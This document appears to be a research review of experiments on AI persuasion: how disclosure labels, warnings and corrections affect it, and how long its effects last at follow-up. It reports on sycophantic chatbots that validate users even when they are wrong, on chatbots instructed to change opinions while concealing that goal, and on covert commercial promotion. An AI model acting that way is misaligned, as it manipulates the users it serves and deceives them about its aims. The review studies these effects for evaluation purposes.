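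When nearly everyone already knows that a chatbot is an AI, adding a label can't show whether that knowledge affects persuasion, so researchers have to change what people believe about their conversation partner. *Artificial Influence?* did this with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, they all talked with ChatGPT, but the researchers told some that it was a human expert and others that it was a layperson. The conversations made people less certain of their beliefs whichever partner they thought they had. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, also found that AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs when participants thought it was human.

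Results are less consistent for other outcomes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. In another, people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know the source. An argument can influence people even if they judge it unpersuasive, so the first result is weak evidence about whether labels suppress persuasion. The second is a reason to be cautious about applying the results on policy arguments to personal advice.

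### Warnings that lower trust but not influence

More explicit warnings can make people trust an AI less without making it less influential. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some people saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A stronger version added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

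Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals (d of 0.18 and 0.16) and made it seem less objective (0.11 for each). They had no significant effect on how right people felt or on whether they intended to repair the conflict. A small benefit is still possible, since the intervals include a reduction of about 0.20 in how right people felt. The experiment also had no group whose chatbot didn't flatter them, so it can't measure how much flattery influenced people without a warning.

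Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found a similar gap with a misleading article by ChatGPT. The article defended trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the first of two experiments, some people first read a passage explaining why AI-written text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but not the article's influence on their reasoning. ChatGPT's own disclaimer ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."), shown to another group at the end of the article, affected neither outcome.

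*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' opinions moved towards the slant of an AI writing assistant's suggestions. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the shift.

Lower trust is therefore poor evidence that a cue has suppressed persuasion. An evaluator who relied on trust ratings might find no later rise in persuasion and conclude that the warning's effect had lasted, when the warning had never reduced persuasion.

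The evidence on advertising labels is less settled. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose one book to receive. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 55.5% when the researchers also warned people about the promotion and marked the books "Sponsored".

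This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. The reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12.5 percentage points to an increase of about 1. Random choice would have produced a figure of about 20%, so the chatbot's promotion added roughly 41 points. The labels and warning may have removed between none and about 30% of that influence.

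### Disclosures and corrections that work on the day

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same AI badge and much more information. Their card read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and showed the position the chatbot would argue for and its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

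Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in the group that received a disclosure, half as much as in the group that received none. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). The researchers measured attitudes only once after the conversation.

The figure of one half is approximate because the experiment had no control condition without a message. If 2 points of each rise would have occurred without any argument, as in the bus example, the disclosure removed 59% of the persuasion. The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most, since people saw the goal, the method and the concealment instruction at the same time.

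Accusations of political bias had a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party, and information about Altman's political donations.

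Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder accusation and 0.86 after the stronger one, so persuasion was 23% and 28% lower than without a warning. The researchers measured agreement again only once, right after the conversation.

Warnings about specific fake content can remove more of its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake (a realistic fake video) of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who saw it without a warning rated his guilt at 2.14 on average, and those who first read that it was a deepfake rated it at 0.62. The average was −0.29 in a control group that saw a version in which background noise drowned out the confession.

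Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,250 people, which also found that a warning before a deepfake reduced its influence without eliminating it. The test measured this in a single session.

The trickle-down economics study comes closest to the classic sleeper-effect design, because its second experiment put a correction after the message. The correction said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it outlined criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence by d = 0.36. When readers also saw a warning about AI beforehand, their answers no longer differed significantly from those of people who had read only neutral statements about economics. Participants answered the questions after a one-minute word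 puzzle.

The table compares the cues that reduced persuasion. The shares for the corrections are rough calculations from the reported test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

| What people learned | When they learned it | Effect without the cue, then with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is trying to persuade them (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during the chat | 12.6, then 6.3 (0–100 scale) | 50% |
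| ChatGPT is biased against their party, stronger version (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Before the chat | 1.20, then 0.86 (0–4 scale) | 28% |
| The video is a deepfake (Clark and Lewandowsky) | Before the video | 2.43, then 0.91 (−3 to 3 scale) | 63% |
| The article is misleading (Spearing and colleagues, 2025) | After the article | Not on a common scale | 43% |
| AI text can be false, and this article is misleading (Spearing and colleagues, 2025) | Before and after the article | Not on a common scale | 76% |

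None of these cues clearly meets the strict condition of suppressing the whole initial effect, although the combination in the last row comes close.

*Labeling AI-generated media online*, which tested labels on misleading AI-generated images, also found that the effect depended on what the label said. Warning labels reduced people's belief in the posts and their stated willingness to share them, while labels that only disclosed the use of AI did not necessarily affect whether people engaged with the posts.

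### Learning about the AI afterwards

People sometimes learn that an AI wrote a text only after reading it, which is the order most favourable to a sleeper effect. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. Late disclosure of concealed AI use lowered the credibility of both a news story and its source. Naming an AI in the byline from the start had no significant effect on credibility.

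In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some learned afterwards that the agency had been caught using AI without saying so. This damaged the posts' credibility more than an AI label on the posts did. Part of the damage may come from the agency's apparent dishonesty rather than its use of AI.

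Neither study lists attitudes towards the messages' subject among its outcomes. The news experiment measured credibility, readability, usefulness and clicks on "read more". The CDC experiment measured credibility, trust, transparency, learning and whether people looked for more information. The sycophancy and trickle-down experiments found that a fall in credibility may not reduce persuasion, so it remains unclear whether late disclosure suppresses persuasion.

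The e-book experiment offers some evidence that late disclosure can affect a real choice. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had promoted books, compared with a non-significant 1.2 points among people who had used an ordinary search page. Most people who had kept their book before the disclosure also kept it afterward. Salvi and colleagues did not ask again on a later day, when some of those who took the dollar might have regretted it.

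### How an immediate test could overstate a safeguard

No AI study has tested how long these reductions last, so the case for measuring them again later is inferred from the same-day results and the older research. That case applies differently to cues that reduce persuasion and cues that don't.

If a label doesn't change persuasion in the immediate post-test, forgetting it shouldn't increase persuasion later, so a delayed post-test would probably also find equal persuasion with and without the label. This might not hold if the label has two opposing effects that cancel out at first. For example, the phrase "expert AI model" might create both respect and suspicion, and one could fade before the other. There is no evidence that this happens.

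The effect of a disclosure that halves persuasion on the first day could fade faster than the effect of the conversation, in which case the share of persuasion it removes will shrink over time. If both effects fade at the same rate, the disclosure will keep removing half of whatever persuasion remains.

The next table starts from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's same-day figures. The later values are hypothetical and assume that the conversation's influence halves every 30 days and the disclosure's influence halves every 15 days.

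| Time since the conversation | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 12.6 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 30 days | 6.3 | 4.7 | 25% |
| 60 days | 3.2 | 2.8 | 13% |

Persuasion never rises in this example, so an evaluator who followed only the people who saw the disclosure would find ordinary decay and suspect no problem. The disclosure has still lost most of its effect, but the evaluator can detect this only by also following people who had the conversation without it. An immediate post-test can therefore overstate a safeguard's lasting effect even without an absolute sleeper effect.

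Older experiments suggest that the protection from an AI label could realistically wear off. In Kumkale and Albarracín's pooled results, discounting cues lost nearly all their effect over time, even though agreement rose no more on average than it did without a message. This loss of protection may therefore be more common than an increase in persuasion over time.

However, the AI disclosures may have a longer-lasting effect if they lead people to argue against the AI during the conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who knew the chatbot's intent reported arguing against its points more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had read the stronger accusation wrote more and were more argumentative. If people rejected the AI's claims during the conversation, there is less persuasion to return once they forget the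 warning. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring attitudes, so they can't establish that it caused the reduction in persuasion. An early warning also doesn't guarantee lasting protection, since the cue came before the message in more than half of the older data sets too.

The inference is stronger for corrections that people read after the message than for a card that prompts them to argue back from the start.

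The size of the error also depends on how much persuasion remains. In the hypothetical example, assuming that the disclosure still halved the effect after 60 days would give an error of only about 1.2 points. If AI persuasion fades quickly, a failing safeguard may matter little by then. The error is more serious when people act within a few weeks, or when a small shift across a large population could change an outcome.

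Fading distrust could help when the AI is correcting a false belief. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, accusations of bias made ChatGPT less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. If people forget the accusation before they forget the explanation, an immediate post-test would overstate how much the accusation weakens the correction in the long run.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned a cue about an AI source and measured attitudes both right away and days or weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2026 experiments, but they varied who did the persuading rather than what participants learned about the persuader. It is less clear whether anyone has run such a test on corrections of AI-written falsehoods.

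Contacting the participants in the existing studies again would not fill the gap, because the groups that originally saw no warning have since received one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told everyone at the end that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, and Ibrahim and colleagues told everyone that the chatbot had been set up to take their side.

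## What follow-ups of AI persuasion have found weeks and months later

In studies that contacted participants again after an AI tried to change their political attitudes, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the effect remained after about a month. The longest follow-up found that about a seventh remained after a median of ten months. Two studies of other outcomes found neither a decline nor a clear increase after two weeks.

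### The first two weeks

In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed Americans after short conversations with an AI. In the first of two experiments, GPT-3.5 argued for legalizing the buying and selling of kidneys, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Each task took about four minutes, and everyone rated the idea from 1 to 9 before and after.

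Right after the conversation, the AI groups had moved d = 0.42 further towards legalisation than the control group. A week later, when 499 of the 632 participants answered again, the difference was 0.26, or about 62% of the initial difference.

The second experiment used GPT-4o and added free trade as a topic. The AI explained either why the participant's own party favoured the policy or why the other party opposed it. The AI group's advantage over the control group fell from d = 0.36 to 0.13 within a week, and the later difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Of the 867 participants, 678 returned for the follow-up.

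Sheen nevertheless describes these arguments as persuasive in the long term, because people who had talked with the AI were still more favourable than before the conversation. But the control group had also become more favourable by then (p = 0.08), so comparing people's later opinions with their starting ones overstates the AI's effect.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no such decline. Its 400 participants rated their intellectual humility, meaning their willingness to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. A reflective conversation with an AI raised these ratings by 0.187 points more than the control condition did, and the difference was still 0.187 fourteen days later. However, the 95% confidence interval for the change between the two dates runs from −0.092 to 0.091, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by about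 half.

The moral-judgment experiment described earlier, which had only about fifty participants, also found no decline after two weeks. Neither study had an AI argue for a government policy, so the effects may have lasted because of what the studies measured, or the results may be due to chance.

### One to two months

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first study after one month. A conversation with GPT-4o had moved UK adults by about 9 points on the first day. At that point, 36% of the effect remained for the first of the study's two rounds of conversations and 42% for the second. If the initial effect on returning participants was typical, roughly 3 to 4 points would remain.

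Hackenburg and colleagues calculated these shares only from people who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both times. The comparison between the immediate and later figures is fairer because both describe the same people. But because all of them had talked with GPT-4o, the follow-up doesn't show how long the effects of the other 18 models lasted, including those the researchers had trained to be more persuasive.

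*Deep canvassing using AI* tested a technique that campaigners normally use on doorsteps, in which a long, sympathetic conversation encourages people to see an issue from someone else's perspective. The researchers randomly assigned 1,111 US adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (d = 0.13) and increased support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.15). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, 30% to 40% of these effects remained, or a d of about 0.04 to 0.06, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

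Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), ran experiments on elections in the US, Canada and Poland, but reported a follow-up only for the US. In the US experiment, 2,306 people talked with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Everyone in the comparison received a persuasive message, so the effect is the gap between the two groups. The gap was about 3.0 points on a 0 to 100 scale right after the conversation.

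More than a month later, 84% of the participants answered again. The gap between the groups had shrunk to 26% of its original size, or about 0.8 points, and was not significantly different from zero.

Their preregistered analysis gives a somewhat higher figure. It uses each person's change in opinion on the first day to predict how much change remained at the follow-up. The coefficient was 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44), so each additional 10 points of change on the first day predicted an additional 3.4 points of change remaining a month later. When the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original opinion, the coefficient fell to 0.25.

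Lin and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made the change last longer. People who followed election news closely would have come across many competing messages, but their changes in candidate preference did not fade significantly faster. Remembering something about the conversation made no clear difference either, but that estimate is imprecise. Compared with people who remembered nothing, those who remembered something may have retained anywhere from slightly less of their initial change to 40 percentage points more.

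The experiments in Canada and Poland had larger immediate effects than the US one. The standard version of each AI moved opinion by about 5 points towards its candidate, so opposing AIs would have left the two groups about 10 points apart. The US follow-up therefore measured persistence in the election with the smallest immediate effect.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which followed people for two months, helped create the impression that AI persuasion lasts. The later experiment with 955 people, mentioned above, supports the finding that AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs. But how long a correction of a false belief lasts may be a poor guide to how long someone will hold a new opinion on a tax or an election candidate.

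### Did stories outlast other arguments?

Sheen's first experiment ran for eighteen weeks and compared four kinds of argument for legal kidney sales. Utilitarian arguments stressed the lives saved, deontological ones stressed people's right to decide about their own bodies, emotional ones appealed to compassion, and narrative ones told stories about patients. The table shows how far each group moved from its starting opinion. Each d value is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so these values are not comparable with the 0.42 above.

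| Argument | Right after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 (p = 0.08) | 0.25 (p = 0.06) |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 (p = 0.19) | 0.08 (p = 0.50) |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 (p = 0.11) | 0.07 (p = 0.54) |
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 (p = 0.045) | 0.24 (p = 0.055) |
| None (control) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 (p = 0.72) | 0.02 (p = 0.83) |

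The thesis does not print a d for narrative arguments right after the conversation, but its test statistic implies 0.52.

According to the thesis abstract, only narrative arguments remained effective at seven weeks. This is true in the sense that only their p-value was below 0.05. It does not show that their effects lasted longer than those of the other arguments, because each p-value comes from comparing a group with its own starting point, not with the other groups.

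At seven weeks, the narrative group had moved only slightly more than the utilitarian group (0.22 versus 0.19). The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance. Sheen's own test found no sign that the five groups had changed by different amounts (p = 0.77). Even if none of the arguments had any lasting effect, running four separate tests would give about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

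At eighteen weeks, the estimated effect of stories was slightly higher than at seven weeks but no longer statistically significant, partly because the group had shrunk from 89 people to 68. The loss of significance therefore does not show that stories had stopped working.

The claim that the arguments as a whole still worked after eighteen weeks has the same problem. By then, 350 of the 632 participants remained. Average support in the combined AI groups was 0.32 points above its starting level, a significant change, while support in the control group had hardly changed (−0.04). But the 0.36-point difference between them was not significant (p = 0.15), with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Since the immediate effect was a little over half a point, the result is compatible with the effect having disappeared completely or having grown.

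A non-significant result at follow-up is equally poor evidence that an effect has vanished. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and persistence, and some of the effect lasted in all of them. The difference between groups was significant in 83% of the simulations right after the conversation, but in only 41% at follow-up. In their own data, the gap between the two AI groups in the share intending to vote for Harris was 3.06 percentage points at first and 2.97 later, while the gap for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04. The intervals for the later figures (0.44 to 5.50 for Harris and −2.55 to 2.64 for Trump) overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the effect lasted for one candidate but not the other.

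### Five to ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the four studies to answer again. In the three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 of 4,055 participants responded and rated every issue they had discussed. The median delay was ten months for two of these studies and five months for the third.

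In the conversations that had a later rating, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is not distinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect.

Here too, one effect was significant and the other was not, but Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the two directly and found that the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4). The evidence that the AI retained a larger share of its initial effect is much weaker, because the humans' remaining effect could have been as large as 1.9 points, the upper end of its interval, which would be 26% of their initial effect. The researchers claim only that the AI retained at least as large a share as the humans did.

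The follow-up was not preregistered, although the researchers reused the statistical models they had registered for the immediate results. Almost a third of the participants did not return. Return rates were similar whether people had talked with an AI or a human, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers checked for effects of attrition.

The fourth study measured donations to Save the Children. On the first day, participants who had talked with an AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who had talked with a professional canvasser. About 4.5 months later, the researchers gave them a new £1 bonus and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the gap between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0).

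These figures do not establish that changes in behaviour fade faster than changes in attitude, though they might suggest it. In the attitude studies, the AI's lead over humans shrank to about 27% of its original size. The estimate for donations is 10%, but its interval reaches 34%, so the two results could be consistent. A second request for money also differs from a repeated question about policy, since some people may feel they have already given.

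The elaboration-likelihood model holds that attitudes last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments, which supports conflicting predictions about how fast AI persuasion should fade. Sheen argues that conversations encourage such thought because people have to put their views into words and respond to objections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their AI systems sent long replies almost instantly, averaging 294 words in the first two studies, which may have left people less opportunity to question the claims. By that reasoning, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', but it did not.

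Neither set of experiments establishes whether conversation makes the change in opinion last. Sheen's thesis had no group that read the same arguments without a conversation. In its second experiment, people who reported a more vivid memory of the conversation had changed their opinion slightly more after a week (a correlation of 0.12), but the accuracy of their memory was unrelated to the change. Being persuaded may also have made the memory more vivid.

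### Comparing the results

The table lists the follow-ups in order of delay. For Sheen's experiments, effects are d values for the difference from the control group. The table uses 0.18 for the first experiment at eighteen weeks because the test statistic and group sizes imply that value, although the thesis gives 0.13.

| Study and outcome | Participants at the start (share lost) | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
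|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheen, second experiment: kidney sales and free trade | 867 (22%) | 1 week | d = 0.36 | d = 0.13 | 36% |
| Sheen, first experiment: kidney sales | 632 (21%) | 1 week | d = 0.42 | d = 0.26 | 62% |
| Moral-judgment experiment | About 50 | 2 weeks | 0.107 | 0.128 | 120% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 400 (at most 14%) | 2 weeks | 0.187 | 0.187 | About 100% |
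| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: UK policies | GPT-4o users who answered both times | 1 month | About 9 points | About 3 to 4 points | 36% to 42% |
| *Deep canvassing using AI*: immigration | 1,111 | 5 weeks | d = 0.13 and 0.15 | d = 0.04 to 0.06 | 30% to 40% |
| Lin and colleagues: US candidates | 2,306 (16%) | Over 1 month | 3.0 points | About 0.8 points | 26% |
| Sheen, first experiment: kidney sales | 632 (29%) | 7 weeks | d = 0.42 | d = 0.14 | 33% |
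| Sheen, first experiment: kidney sales | 632 (45%) | 18 weeks | d = 0.42 | d = 0.18 | 43% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: UK policies, AI | 4,055 (31%), AI and human persuaders together | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: UK policies, humans | Same participants | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

Most follow-ups found ordinary decay. On political topics, an estimated 26% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month to seven weeks, even though the studies used different models, issues and countries. An evaluator who has only an immediate post-test of a political conversation could reasonably guess that about a third of the effect will remain after a month.

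That guess would be less reliable for other subjects. The two studies with no decline measured moral judgments and intellectual humility, and both followed people for only two weeks. Sheen's second experiment is the only one here that compares topics under the same conditions. People were expected to have firmer views on free trade than on kidney sales, which would make those views harder for the AI to change. But opinions on the two topics had moved by about the same amount right after the conversation (d = 0.27 for both) and a week later (0.25 for free trade and 0.23 for kidney sales).

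Retention also depends on how researchers calculate it. In the US election study, retention for candidate preference was 26% when comparing the two groups, 34% when using each person's first-day change, and 25% when also assuming that dropouts returned to their old views. For the stated intention to vote for Trump, the second method gives 63%. A difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two studies may therefore reflect their methods more than their AI systems.

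Retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains at follow-up, is especially unstable when the immediate effect is small. An error of 1 point at follow-up changes retention by 10 percentage points if the conversation initially moved people by 10 points, but by about 33 if it moved them by 3.

Retention may also be low because some people at first answered to please the researchers, rather than because they changed their minds and then changed them back. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way, which is a good reason to think that some of the persuasion was real. Such answers could still have inflated the first measurement.

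Decay also shrinks the gaps between persuaders. The AI led the humans by 5.6 points right after the conversation and by 1.5 points at the follow-up. The lead would have shrunk even if both had retained the same share of their effects, to about 0.8 points at 14% retention. An immediate test can therefore rank persuaders correctly but greatly overstate how much the choice between them matters months later.

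### Why one follow-up does not fix the curve

An immediate post-test and a single follow-up can't show whether an effect fades by the same proportion each month. If it did, retention of 36% to 42% after one month would imply a half-life of 20 to 24 days. Less than 0.02% of the effect would remain after ten months, so an AI's initial effect of 12.9 points on opinion would shrink to at most about 0.002 points.

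Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 1.9 points, and even the lower end of their interval, 0.4, is far above what constant decay predicts. The mix of delays does not explain the discrepancy, because constant decay would have left only about 1% of the effect even if everyone had answered after five months instead of ten. A constant rate that leaves 14% at ten months overestimates how much of the effect remained after the first month, putting it at 82%.

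The comparison is only suggestive because it combines two sets of experiments. Both used UK adults and the same kind of 0 to 100 rating, but the 2026 study used newer models, different issues and longer conversations. Some participants also discussed the same issue more than once.

Still, decay that slows over time would be unsurprising. Some people may drop a new opinion within days, while others make it part of how they think about the subject. As the first group returns to its old views, the second accounts for more of the remaining effect. Answers given to please the researchers would also disappear early.

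Even two follow-ups may not show how an effect decays between and after them. Suppose that 39% of an effect remains after one month and 14% after ten. One curve that fits has a part that vanishes within the first month and another part with a half-life of six months. Another curve that fits falls in proportion to a power of the time elapsed, so its decline keeps slowing and it has no fixed half-life. The first curve predicts that 31% remains after three months and 3% after two years, while the second predicts 24% and 9%. An evaluator interested in an election three months away would need a measurement near that date, because results from one month and ten months don't determine how much of the effect remains at three.

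### Repeated conversations

Most of these experiments tested the lasting effect of a single conversation on a topic. Many people use AI every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people have such conversations.

For the *Talk2AI* dataset (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of four AI models and had each person repeatedly discuss one topic with it over four weeks, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. This design can show how opinions develop during continued use, but not how long the first conversation's effect would have lasted, because each later measurement also reflects the conversations in between.

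Research on ordinary messages suggests that repetition may not make persuasion permanent. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* gave 2,588 people one or three messages about climate change, spaced two days or a week apart, and followed them for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effect last longer, but only in the short term. Repeated conversations with an AI might work differently because it can adapt its arguments from one conversation to the next.

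Repeated use can also change people's beliefs without teaching them to judge new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged true and false information over four weeks. They did much better while a persuasive AI was helping them, but when they then judged new items without it, their accuracy declined from week to week. These unaided judgments tested skill rather than whether earlier changes in belief lasted, so participants may still have rejected the false claims that the AI had corrected.

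### Why these studies are weak tests of the sleeper effect

The decay in these studies is not strong evidence against a sleeper effect, because a strong test requires a discounting cue that suppresses persuasion at first. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants in the 2026 experiments whether their partner was a human or an AI. In Sheen's second experiment, the AI mentioned political parties, but both versions gave people a reason to agree.

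The US election experiment comes closer. According to Nature Asia (2025), its participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a detailed disclosure of this kind halved persuasion. If this knowledge had suppressed most of the effect and then lost its influence, the gap between the two groups might have widened over the following month, but it narrowed. Because all participants had the same information, the experiment can't show whether it suppressed persuasion at all.

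Lin and colleagues' main analysis was not designed to find a sleeper effect either. They define persistence as the share of the initial change that remains, and state that an effect which appears only at follow-up is different. They also assume that dropouts returned to their old opinions, which guards against overstating persistence but could hide a delayed rise.

These follow-ups still help in planning a strong test because they show roughly how much of a message's effect remains, which limits any later rise. If 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remains after a month, a warning that initially removes half of the effect cannot produce a rise by then, even if the warning no longer has any influence. The effect would start at 50% of its full strength and end at no more than 42%. For a rise after one month, the warning would have to remove more than about 58% of the effect on the first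 day. For a rise after ten months, it would have to remove more than 86%.

By this calculation, neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure nor the accusations of political bias, which had a smaller effect, would be likely to cause an absolute sleeper effect at one month, assuming persuasion in those experiments fades at the same rate as in the 2025 follow-up. A rise might still appear sooner. If 62% of the persuasive effect remained after a week, as in Sheen's first experiment, persuasion could rise slightly after a disclosure that had initially halved it, but only if people had almost completely stopped taking the disclosure into account by then.

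## How to add delayed post-tests to an AI persuasion evaluation

To find out whether a warning about an AI wears off before the AI's arguments do, an evaluator has to vary the warning and measure opinion on several later dates in the same experiment. The design below has four groups and four measurement dates, and uses the earlier example of an AI that argues for free city buses.

### Four groups

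Participants rate several policies from 0 to 100, with free buses somewhere in the list. Software then randomly assigns each person to a group.

| Group | What participants receive | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Message-only | The AI argues for free buses, then a neutral note appears | How much the argument persuades by itself, and how quickly that fades |
| Cue after | The AI argues for free buses, then a warning appears | Whether persuasion rises as the warning loses its influence |
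| Cue before | A warning appears, then the AI argues for free buses | Whether a warning lasts longer when people see it first |
| No-message control | The AI chats about cooking, then a neutral note appears | How opinion changes without any argument |

The neutral note follows Pratkanis and colleagues, whose message-only group read a note saying that future articles would cover the topic. Without such a note, the cue-after group would differ from the others in how much it read as well as in what it read. The one-sided cards that Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group would not work as a control here, because they can persuade people too.

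The warning might say that the chatbot was instructed to change people's opinions and left out evidence against free buses. It has to be true, because a false warning would give participants a second false belief that the evaluator would need to correct. A pilot study can measure how much persuasion each version removes. Based on earlier follow-ups, a warning would have to remove more than about 58% of the persuasion on the first day for persuasion to be higher a month later than it was that day. The early and late warnings should also remove similar amounts. Otherwise, a later difference between the two groups might come from the warning's strength rather than its position.

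Ratings alone may be a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The first study compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and their effects on support for the petition were almost unrelated to their effects on signing (a correlation of 0.05). An evaluator who cares about actions should measure one at the later dates too. Because people can sign a petition only once, and signing might strengthen their opinion, it is safer to offer each person the petition once, after their final rating, and to randomly assign whether that happens on the first day or later.

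### Four measurement dates

The evaluator measures opinion on the day of exposure and again after one week, one month and three months. In the earlier worked example with the strong warning, an evaluator who tested only on the first day and after three months would find effects of 1.0 and 3.5 points and miss the peak of 5.9 points after one month.

A one-week post-test may be the only one to show a rise if the conversation's influence fades quickly. A one-month post-test can be compared with most existing follow-ups of political persuasion. A three-month post-test is closer to the time over which a campaign might hope to influence people, and the size of the effect by then is still uncertain.

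Missing a peak is a real risk, since Pratkanis and colleagues observed a rise and fall within a single session. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* acknowledges that a single follow-up after about two weeks cannot show the full course of a change in belief.

Ideally, each person answers on the first day and on one randomly chosen later date. Asking everyone on all four dates would need far fewer people, but each survey would remind them of free buses and could affect their next answer.

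### How to test for a sleeper effect

The test compares two changes:

Sleeper effect = (cue group later − cue group on the first day) − (control later − control on the first day)

Suppose the cue-after group's average rises from 53 to 59 in a month, while the control group's rises from 52 to 54. The estimate is 6 − 2 = 4 points. In their six-week experiment, Pratkanis and colleagues used an equivalent test on only the cue group and the no-message control, checking whether opinion had changed by different amounts in the two.

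The evaluator must also check that the cue group did not start below the control group. If it did, its later rise could be a boomerang effect fading. The report should give the gap between the message-only and cue groups on every test date to show how much the warning still reduces persuasion.

Two cue groups and three later dates give six possible tests for a sleeper effect. If no effect existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. The evaluator should therefore choose one main test before collecting data, such as the cue-after group at one month, and apply a stricter standard to the rest.

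### When the first answer affects the second

Someone who says in a survey that free buses are a bad idea may repeat that answer a month later because she remembers it or wants to be consistent. This could hide a sleeper effect, since people in the cue group give their first answer when the warning's effect is strongest.

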